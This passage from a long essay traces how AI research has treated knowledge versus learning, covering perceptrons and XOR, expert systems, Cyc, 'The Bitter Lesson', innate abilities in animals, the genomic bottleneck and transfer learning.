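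The guarantee has a catch in the word "if". Suppose that two friends have dinner and a perceptron must answer "yes" when exactly one of them has paid. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first friend has paid and $x_2$ be 1 if the other has. The four cases require

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any that do. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR).

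In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved general limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. For example, a small perceptron can distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is one connected object or several.

Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were finished. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, later agreed that it had proved much less, and that it was misleading to suggest that single-layer networks were the heart of the subject. He admitted some hostility, because he thought money and effort were being wasted on practical applications, but he pointed out that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. He thought the question was what the networks were good for, which didn't interest researchers who wanted a verdict on the whole approach.

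The single-layer perceptron's failure at XOR doesn't fit the knowledge premise very well. XOR has only four cases, and the trainer could show the perceptron all of them a million times. It still failed, because no setting of its weights could represent the answer. Schank was right that technique achieves little without knowledge, but knowledge also needs a technique that can represent it, and researchers took a long time to find one.

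### Shells and their engines

MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics, had several hundred rules taken from physicians. A rule might conclude that an organism probably belongs to a certain family if a laboratory stain gives one result and the cells have a particular shape. To identify an organism, MYCIN's inference engine collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If another rule could determine whether a condition was met, the engine tried that rule next. Otherwise, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

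None of this is specifically medical, so the researchers could take out the rules and keep the rest. The result, EMYCIN (for "empty MYCIN"), was among the earliest expert-system shells. Other people could fill it with rules about lung disease or structural engineering. EMYCIN separated a general method from the knowledge of a task, as Newell and Simon had done in GPS, but now companies could sell the general part on its own.

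Schank thought the inference engine was popular for commercial reasons. Building an expert system for one client is slow and expensive, and the work has to start again for the next client. The investors who came into AI in the early 1980s wanted a product that a company could package and sell many times, and only the inference engine, sold as a shell, met that requirement.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known champion of expert systems, liked to say that their power lay in the knowledge, and most of their inventors likewise didn't regard the engine as the clever part. It needed to do little more than match conditions and keep track of what it had established. Only the brochures presented the shell as a magic bullet. What happened to its buyers is evidence for Schank's premise, since a shell does nothing until somebody has done the work of filling it with knowledge.

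Writing the rules was harder than it sounded, because the exceptions seemed endless. Waltz repeats an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The rule that birds can fly needs an exception for penguins and ostriches, but also for dead birds, birds with their feet in cement, and birds that have had an electric shock every time they tried to fly. A narrow subject, such as the organisms in a hospital laboratory, hides the problem because few such exceptions come up.

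### Connectionism and the hope of emergence

Neural networks came back in the 1980s under the name connectionism. Backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to train networks with more than one layer, and such networks could learn XOR. The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues, made the approach famous. Schank suspected connectionism's followers of believing in the invention from the garage.

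Daniel Hillis had already carefully discussed the hope that intelligence would emerge from unplanned connections. He was in a position to try it, having designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 small processors working at the same time. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* (Hillis, 1988) starts from phenomena such as whirlpools, which arise from simple rules about water molecules, none of which mentions a whirlpool. If thought arose from neurons in the same way, an engineer could connect enough artificial neurons and wait. Hillis called this idea "seductive" because it would let people build an intelligence without understanding one. He rejected it as a plan because the word "emergence" gives a builder no guidance about what to connect to what, or why it should work.

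Hillis did think that a little understanding might help a lot. Physicists can reproduce turbulence with a crude simulation in which identical particles move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another. The particles are quite unlike real molecules, but the simulation produces realistic whirlpools. Hillis noted, though, that the people who built the model knew a lot about fluids, so they knew which features they could leave out. He had also run a simulated evolution that bred efficient programs for sorting numbers. He didn't understand how the programs worked, and said that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

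Hillis also estimated how much information such a machine would have to store. Experiments on memorising syllables suggest that people store well under 100 bits a second. Someone who learned at 100 bits a second for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would have at most 50 billion bits by the age of twenty. The rates people actually sustain seem to be a few bits a second at most, so he settled on $10^9$ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. Turing had reached the same figure by guessing from the likely capacity of the brain. Hillis found the estimate encouraging as an engineer but distressing as a human being, because his lifetime of memories would fit on a reel of tape.

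Hillis guessed that an emergent system would not be intelligent by itself, but that intelligence could grow in it. People would have to inoculate it "with human knowledge", in a process rather like teaching a child, which he expected to be "tricky and uncertain". This is hardly the view Schank was mocking, because the system would still have to accumulate knowledge.

Papert and Minsky objected for a different reason. They thought that connectionists and their opponents were both wrong to look for one mechanism behind everything. Papert wrote that knowing how life began doesn't explain how the tiger got its stripes, and that a mechanism common to all thinking would explain equally little about the difference between playing chess and falling in love. The connectionists' own XOR network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn its four cases. People could see this as impressive or as slow, but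 Papert wanted a theory that explained the number. He observed that learning to say "yes" to either of the two "yes" cases alone was much easier than learning both in one network. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, combining tasks in this way can make them harder by an arbitrarily large factor. He suspected that connectionist theory rested on "quicksand", because all its examples were toy problems and nobody had shown that the networks would still work at a realistic size.

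Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, was equally critical of symbolic systems, which he found too rigid to cope with exceptions. A mind hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" uses a picture of the scene, a script for giving and guesses about motives, among other things. He thought no single representation could do all of this, and he blamed the search for one on envy of physics. Because brains evolved and have thousands of specialised parts, he recommended biology as the model, along with systems that combine several methods and can switch when one gets stuck.

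Much of the pessimism about networks was mistaken. Minsky judged connectionist networks unable to parse sentences or handle complex structures of knowledge, and large language models now do both. Papert's doubts about scale were reasonable in 1988, when there was no evidence either way, but they turned out to be wrong. Neither man's main point was about scale, however. Minsky remarked that even a seemingly neutral network has a built-in assumption about which things count as similar, and this remark has held up better than his list of things networks couldn't do.

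### Cyc, which accepted the labour

Douglas Lenat decided to do the labour that others were trying to avoid. In 1984 he started Cyc (from "encyclopaedia") at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He aimed to write down, in a formal language that a computer could reason with, the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already has it.

Lenat had come to this after learning disappointed him. His 1970s program AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It started with elementary ideas about sets and arrived at numbers and primes, but then found little more of interest. He concluded that a program can't discover much if it knows little.

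Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the general argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which they presented in 1987 and published in a longer form in 1991. Their "knowledge principle", which is nearly the same as Schank's knowledge premise, holds that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well, because search and reasoning alone are not enough. They added a "breadth hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent agent responds to the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with some distant subject. An expert system can do neither. Lenat's favourite example was a program for skin diseases that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car. The two also insisted on testing ideas on large problems, since small ones leave out the details that later cause trouble.

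Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand, which would be slow. Once the program knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would learn faster by reading, and its human staff would become tutors who answered its questions. They expected reading to take over from hand entry around the middle of the 1990s. When the program reached the limits of what people know, it would have to make discoveries of its own. They chose this order because they reasoned that new knowledge attaches to old, so a learner who starts with almost nothing can learn very little. Schank's premise about order rests on the same idea.

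The staff often worked from pairs of sentences, such as "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows from these that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The staff then had to write down the general rule that people outlive the events that sadden them. Contradictions soon appeared. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The project divided the knowledge into contexts so that a statement could be true in a novel but not outside it.

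In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. In a 1995 progress report, he wrote that a "person-century" of effort had produced about a million hand-written axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. By his original estimate the hard part should have been over, but Cyc was not learning mainly by reading, and it never did. Work continued at Lenat's company, Cycorp, beyond his death in 2023. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a long history of the project, puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Assertions and rules are different units, but the number of assertions is about a hundred times his 1986 figure.

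Most verdicts on Cyc are harsh. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in 1991 that they had gone straight from a broad conviction to a huge programming project, without a theory of what knowledge is or how it relates to the world. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos considers Cyc a failure in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), and Liu agrees. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to the aim, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. Most of the system was private, which made it hard for outsiders to assess.

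Cyc did have paying customers, including hospitals and intelligence agencies. In Lenat's last paper, written in 2023, he and Marcus argued that language models are fluent but unreliable, and that a system like Cyc, which can lay out every step of its reasoning, has what the models lack. That may be true for particular uses, but it is a much smaller claim than the one in the plan.

Lenat followed Schank's advice to put in all the facts more faithfully than anyone else has, and it didn't work. Turing estimated that sixty workers would need 3,000 person-years to program a finished adult mind. Lenat's project, Cyc, used two-thirds of that without getting past the opening stage. Defenders of hand entry can always say that the threshold was a little further on. This can't be disproved, but it is less convincing at 30 million assertions than it was at one million.

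Schank might have answered that Lenat put in the wrong things. He thought that people remember stories and reason from old cases to new ones, whereas Cyc consisted largely of general statements in logic. Perhaps a Cyc made of stories would have done better, though a year of hand entry hardly improved his own group's program, FRUMP.

Cyc does not disprove the premise that a machine needs millions of pieces of common sense. Lenat, Feigenbaum and Schank may all have been right about that and wrong about how the machine could get them. Waltz had already made this distinction in 1988, when Cyc was four years old. He agreed that an intelligent system would be huge, but he thought its size would make writing it by hand too slow and unreliable, so it would have to learn much of its structure from experience.

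### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned this distinction into a general rule. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019, he argued that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He meant search and learning, because both keep improving as computers get faster.

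Sutton thought the same pattern had recurred across the field. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and a cruder method that uses far more computation overtakes them. In chess, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with massive search, while other researchers had been trying to capture how grandmasters think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Schank had wanted a theory of language understanding to drive speech recognition, an approach that also lost to statistical methods. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced edge detectors and shape descriptions designed by people. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in the ability to discover things rather than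 what people have already discovered.

Sutton's essay resembles the magic bullet in recommending a few general methods and more powerful machines, the power strategy that Minsky and Papert had rejected in 1974. But he objected to people writing knowledge into machines, not to machines knowing a lot. A network that has learned to see contains an enormous amount of information about what things look like, all learned from examples. Cyc fits the pattern he criticized better than any of his own cases, and his argument does not contradict the knowledge premise.

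His own examples are less clear-cut than he made them seem. Search was decisive for Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, but the machine also relied on a good deal of human chess knowledge. It evaluated positions using some 8,000 features that its engineers had designed and tuned with help from grandmasters, and it had a library of openings.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, made this kind of objection within days in a reply called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful methods still relied on human ingenuity, which Sutton was not counting. The networks that succeeded in vision are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so they treat a cat in the left corner as similar to a cat in the right corner before any training begins. People built in this knowledge because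 a network would otherwise need far more examples to learn it. People also choose a network's architecture for the problem and collect the data. Brooks added that computation was no longer getting cheaper as fast as it used to, and that training on ever larger machines uses a great deal of energy.

Later evidence favours Sutton on part of this disagreement. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network without the convolutional design could match or beat the best convolutional networks at recognising images if it first trained on a very large number of them. With fewer images it did worse than convolutional networks. So the built-in assumption had reduced the amount of data needed, as Brooks held, but more data and computation could replace it, as Sutton would have predicted. Companies have also kept increasing the computation they use, mainly by spending more on it.

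Brooks's point about data is harder to answer. ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which vision networks made their breakthrough in 2012, holds about 14 million pictures. Nearly 50,000 people recruited over the internet sorted and labelled them. Their work was much simpler than that of Lenat's staff, and none of them had to explain what makes a cat a cat, but the networks learned from their answers.

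## Whether people and animals learn from scratch

Children learn to recognise cats without anybody labelling millions of pictures for them. Schank's premise is that people became intelligent by slowly learning what they know, and he hoped machines could do the same. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1972 paper in which he wanted a program to learn as a child does "instead of being spoon-fed the tremendous information necessary". But if children start out with a good deal already in place, we can infer from the length of childhood only how long it takes to develop the rest.

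Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compared how many labelled examples networks and children learn from. One program for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to hear as many answers. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a better way of finding patterns without labels. Zador, a neuroscientist, thought most of the difference came from the genome.

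### Animals soon after birth

Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, colts walk within hours, and squirrels jump from tree to tree within months. A colt gets a little practice first, so experiments that separate inheritance from upbringing are better evidence. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When a foster mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

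Zador's explanation is that an animal that has to learn everything may die before it has done so. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If adults of both species perform equally well, the first species will displace its rival. Learning is useful when an animal's surroundings change within its lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

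Most abilities are partly inborn and partly learned. Rats have "place cells", brain cells that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps seems to be inborn, but the map itself depends on the place.

It can be hard to tell what is inborn from what is learned. Zador mentions monkeys that had never seen a face and preferred faces as soon as they saw some. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard reported on monkeys whose keepers had worn masks from the start. These monkeys looked at hands more than faces, and they lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. This result makes Zador's view of the face circuitry as an inborn scaffold doubtful, at least for the patches.

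Researchers can't ethically raise a human baby in an empty room, and newborn babies sit through only a few test trials. Samantha Wood and Justin Wood therefore used newly hatched chicks, as they explain in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (2015). Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see. Each chick lives alone in a chamber whose only object is a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and stay near it. In the tests, one screen shows the familiar object, often from a new angle, and another shows an unfamiliar one, while a computer records where the chick goes.

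*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports three experiments in which some chicks lived with an object that had surfaces and others with a line drawing of it. The object turned through only 60° in one experiment and through a full circle in another, and the third used new flat shapes. The chicks that had lived with surfaces recognised their object in all three experiments, but those that had lived with line drawings failed. So a chick can learn to recognise objects from very little experience, but that experience must include objects with surfaces.

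That still leaves open what the chick inherits. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), the same laboratory simulated the chicks' chambers in a video game engine and trained neural networks on what a chick would have seen there. The networks developed recognition skills similar to the chicks'. So a chick needn't inherit any knowledge of particular objects, or even much knowledge of objects in general. It does need to inherit a brain that learns well from moving images and the urge to keep looking at one thing, and the networks' designers supplied the equivalents of both.

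### What infants expect of objects

Babies can't follow a moving object around a room, so psychologists usually measure how long they look. If an infant looks longer at an impossible event than at a similar possible one, the psychologist infers that the infant expected something else. Lake and colleagues review many such studies. By two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths, continue to exist when hidden and not pass through one another. At around six months they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to get through a barrier. Their expectations about support, containment and collisions develop over the rest of the first year. Many psychologists call the earliest of these expectations "core knowledge" and think they are inborn. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether they are.

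The best-known experiment shows why some psychologists remain sceptical. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through half a circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it appeared to swing right through it. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, which suggests that they remembered the hidden box. But that swing was also longer, and in 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants preferred the longer swing even when there was no box, perhaps just because there was more movement to watch. Other evidence that infants remember hidden objects comes from experiments where they look longer at other kinds of impossible event, but similar doubts apply to much of this research.

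Newborns sometimes do worse than the theory of core knowledge would suggest. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The infants seemed to see one rod, since they were afterwards more surprised by two short pieces than by a whole rod. Alan Slater and colleagues found the opposite in newborns in 1990. Either infants learn in their first four months that things that move together are connected, or their vision has to mature before they can use knowledge they already have. Later work by Eloisa Valenza and colleagues favours the second explanation, because newborns do see one rod if the motion is jerky enough for them to detect.

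A famous finding that infants prefer helpful characters has replicated much less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet play in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed him down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, including all twelve of the six-month-olds. A replication by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, tested several hundred infants, and only about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. This result has little bearing on what infants know about objects, but it is a good reason not to base a theory of inborn knowledge on so few infants.

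### What takes years

Humans have an unusually long childhood and spend much of it practising. In a 2012 study by Karen Adolph and colleagues, toddlers at play averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Most people say their first words at around a year old and keep learning new ones for decades. In the 1970s, the psychologist Katherine Nelson found that children of three or four could already describe a meal at McDonald's in roughly the right order. Their descriptions are more or less Schank's scripts, which nobody has suggested children inherit.

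Kittens start life with part of the ability to see, but they need experience to keep it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes in kittens that have barely seen anything. In the 1960s they sewed one eyelid of young kittens shut for the first months of life. When they reopened the eye, hardly any cells in the visual cortex responded to it. The same treatment had little effect on adult cats.

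The evidence on children is less exact, but some of it comes from a randomised trial. In Bucharest, Charles Nelson and colleagues followed 136 young children from Romanian institutions, where a few overworked staff looked after large groups. They assigned half at random to foster families. At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 for the children assigned to stay in the institutions and 81 for the foster group, while children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. This kind of neglect deprives children of much more than information, so the gap doesn't measure how much a child learns. But it does show that children's intelligence falls far short of normal without a reasonable upbringing, even though they have a human genome.

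Schank's premise about people therefore seems right for the things he cared about most, such as language, customs and stories. It is wrong for seeing and moving, and probably for some expectations about objects.

### Why the genome can't list the connections

Zador had a second argument, which limits what form the inheritance can take. A human genome has about three billion base pairs. There are four kinds of base, so each position holds two bits:

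$$3\times10^{9} \times 2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and, at a thousand connections each, some $10^{14}$ synapses. To name the neuron at the far end of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A complete list of connections would then need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

without recording how strong any of them are. This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador wrote "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his own figures give, but much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the real shortfall must be larger.

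The genome of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could list all of its wiring without compression. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries, and its genome of roughly a hundred million base pairs could hold two thousand such tables. In larger animals, the genome can hold only rules for growing the wiring. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. More useful rules might guide a growing nerve fibre by chemical markers on other cells, or repeat one small circuit throughout the cortex.

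The arithmetic sets an upper limit on what an animal can inherit, but it doesn't show that the animal inherits anything useful. A genome that wired the brain at random would also fit within the limit. Zador relies on the examples of spiders and deer mice to show that animals inherit useful behavior. The limit is also fairly loose. Turing and Hillis both put an adult mind's store of information at around $10^9$ bits, and the genome could hold six times that. These rough estimates suggest there is room for quite a lot of inborn knowledge, provided it compresses well.

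Zador also suspected that the limit is useful, because only fairly general rules would fit through such a "genomic bottleneck". In support, he noted that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than forty times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been bigger. This is weak evidence, since most of the extra DNA in lungfish is repeated sequences.

### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

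Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair generates all the large network's weights, although the small network has far too few weights to memorise them.

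Training alternates between the two networks. The large network trains on the task for a short while. The small network then trains to reproduce the resulting weights and manages only an approximation, which becomes the large network's new starting point. After many rounds, the large network settles on weights that both work and compress well. The researchers wanted to minimise

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G),$$

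where $E_0(G)$ is the error of the large network when it has just grown from the genome $G$ and has had no training of its own, $H(G)$ is the size of the genome, and $\gamma$ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

Networks generated from much smaller genomes kept much of the trained networks' ability before any training of their own. On handwritten digits, the large network, with 636,010 adjustable numbers, reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, produced a network that got 94% right before it had seen any digits. With a genome of 613 numbers, the score was still 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their general size. On small colour photographs, a 92-fold compression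 gave 76% accuracy without training, against 89% for a trained network. In the video game *BeamRider*, the untrained network played almost perfectly even at about 3,500-fold compression.

The researchers had hoped the compressed networks would also learn faster, but mostly they didn't. They performed better at the start, then improved along the same curve as any other network. A network with inborn skill at recognising digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers had more success with a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for running forwards. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled or slid along on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

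For the digits, producing the inborn skill took about four times as much training as learning to read from scratch. The group ran 500 rounds with 10,000 images in each, or about 83 passes through the training set, while an ordinary network needed about 20. This doesn't count the training of the small network. The benefit comes later, when anyone can grow more copies from the same genome without repeating this training.

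The method also differs from evolution in an important way, because what the large network learns goes straight back into the genome, whereas a mouse that learns to dig better doesn't pass the lesson on to its pups through its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that natural selection has a similar effect in the end, since animals that quickly learn a vital skill leave more offspring, and later generations may eventually be born with it.

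Other groups have varied the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version whose genome stores a range of likely strengths for each connection, which is probably closer to how brains grow. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the links between the modules of a larger one. The number of values they had to train barely rose as the memory tasks got harder. But they still trained the output connections in the usual way, so their result doesn't measure untrained ability. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and their weights followed a different distribution,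 so the exact figure may not be reliable.

### Moravec's paradox

There is an older argument that people inherit most of their intelligence. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Erdil (2024) gives a neater example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers, which people find hard, in the 1950s, but they did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

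Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easy, he thought, because we inherit most of the ability. If he was right, Schank focused on the easier part of learning when he described how arduous it is for a ten-year-old, who has already been able to see and move for years.

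In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a paradox. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because abstract reasoning may depend on all the mechanisms that evolved earlier rather than being a separate skill.

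Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012. That year's winning network started from random weights and trained for less than a week. People had designed it and labelled its pictures, but it didn't need a billion years. The age of a skill may indicate how long natural selection took to produce it, but it is a poor guide to how long any other method would take.

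### Evolution as pretraining

If evolution did much of the learning, a newborn may resemble a pretrained network. Lake and colleagues drew this comparison from the video game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A professional player practiced for about two hours, while DeepMind's game-playing network trained for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of video and then matched the professional within twenty minutes.

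A reviewer complained that the contest was unfair, because the people had years of experience and the network started with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people "never start completely from scratch". Some supporters of deep learning counted evolution as a huge pretraining phase. Lake and colleagues doubted that a network could reach the same starting point by adjusting weights in a fixed design, however much data it had. Natural selection also changes the design, whereas in AI the researchers do that themselves. Some of the gap has closed since then. In 2021 EfficientZero, which started from random weights, beat typical human scores on about half of 26 Atari games after two hours' play on each.

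The comparison came up again in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, which it can't have learned from rewards. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a good starting point when nobody can rerun evolution itself. Patel replied that evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge", not the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, and added that pretraining supplies both facts and general problem-solving abilities.

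Patel's distinction is too sharp. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine even if they have never met a fox, and this is knowledge by any ordinary standard. But he was right that the two processes pass on very different amounts of information. The version of the Llama 3 language model he mentioned has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the capacity of the genome. A copy of the model is also complete at once, while a brain has to grow from a genome and then develop during childhood.

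Evolution also works differently from pretraining. Natural selection gets very little information from each animal, mainly how many offspring it left, so Turing's warning about teaching a poem by blows applies to it. Pretraining measures an error at every token and computes a correction for every weight. This helps explain why pretraining takes months, while evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's count, "countless quadrillions" of individuals.

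Zador thought that training a network from random weights corresponds to evolution and learning combined, and half-seriously suggested calling it "supervised evolution". It is therefore misleading to compare a child's few years of learning with a network's whole training. But likening pretraining to evolution gives the network too much credit, because evolution had no textbook or earlier learner to copy. Language models train on text by people who had already inherited their brains and spent years learning, so pretraining starts from the results of the process it is supposed to imitate.

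Inborn structure is a shortcut for a newborn zebra, which never has to work out how to run. That structure evolved over many generations, in which the animals that ran badly tended to get eaten. Schank was wrong to suppose that people build up their intelligence entirely within one lifetime, but including what they inherit means that human intelligence took much longer to develop. This supports the view that somebody or something must accumulate intelligence once, but not that each new learner must repeat the process. It also leaves open how slow the first accumulation has to be, because natural selection works blindly and on very little feedback, and a machine's makers don't have to.

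## Reusing what another network has learned

A foal inherits the ability to run, but nothing its mother has learned about the local lions. A neural network can inherit what another network has learned, because a computer can copy the weights exactly.

Copying is also fast. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 140 gigabytes of a model like Llama 3 in about 19 minutes. A machine that then runs the same calculation with the same weights gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, apart from tiny rounding differences.

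People can't pass on knowledge this way. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made backpropagation famous, has pointed out that one brain's connection strengths would be useless in another, because no two brains have the same neurons wired in the same way. Teachers have to put what they know into words instead, and Schank himself thought that people know much that they can't say.

Copies of a network can also divide up the learning and merge the results, which children who have each read a different book can't do. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) trained networks to find objects in photographs, with one copy of the network on each of eight processors. Each copy processed two photographs at a time, and then all eight applied the combined correction.

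### When reuse pays

Suppose that pretraining costs $P$, that learning one task from scratch costs $s$, and that learning it from the pretrained weights costs $f$. Someone with $n$ tasks pays $ns$ without pretraining and $P + nf$ with it. If $s$ is larger than $f$, reuse is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{P}{s-f}.$$

The experiments by He and colleagues provide realistic numbers. Their networks pretrained on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, going through them a hundred times at 224 × 224 pixels. Fine-tuning took about 24 passes through the 118,000 photographs of another collection, COCO, at 800 × 1,333 pixels. Training from scratch took about 72 passes. The number of pixels is a rough measure of the computing work, and it gives

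$$P \approx 6.42\times10^{12}, \quad s \approx 9.08\times10^{12}, \quad f \approx 3.03\times10^{12}, \qquad \frac{P}{s-f} \approx 1.06.$$

Pretraining therefore became worthwhile with the second task. Someone who needed only one object detector could just as well have trained it from scratch, unless pretrained weights were already available online. For a person who downloads those weights, $P$ is zero, so reuse is worthwhile from the first task.

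The answer depends heavily on the unit. If every picture counts the same whatever its size, reuse reduces the total only from the 23rd task onward. If the unit is labelling effort, reuse never saves any in this example, because both methods used the same 118,000 labelled photographs of the new task. The formula also assumes that both methods end up equally good. With too few examples, a network trained from scratch may never match one that reuses earlier learning, which makes $s$ effectively infinite.

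### From Thrun's question to ULMFiT

In 1996 the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun published a paper titled "Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?" He had in mind a learner that faces one task after another and, as *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning* (2017) summarizes it, has to learn each new one quickly by building on earlier experience. Schank wanted much the same. In Thrun's test, a program saw one photograph of a new object and one of something else, and then had to tell further photographs apart. Guessing would get 50% right, ordinary methods got about 60%, and the best methods that had been trained on other objects got about 75%.

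Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, worked out which parts of a network are worth reusing. They randomly split ImageNet's thousand categories in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of one network into a new one and froze them, so that further training couldn't change them. They trained the remaining layers from random weights on the other half of the categories.

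The first layer of such a network nearly always detects edges and patches of colour. It transferred almost perfectly, and so did the second. Transferring the third layer reduced accuracy a little, and transferring the layers above it reduced accuracy more. A control experiment showed that much of the loss in the middle layers was unrelated to the new task. Some networks were given back their own frozen layers, and the rest of their layers were retrained on the original task. These networks should have recovered completely, but they did worse when the split between frozen and retrained layers fell in the middle. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another while they trained together, and retraining only the upper ones didn't restore that arrangement. Specialisation to the original task was the main problem only in layers six and seven.

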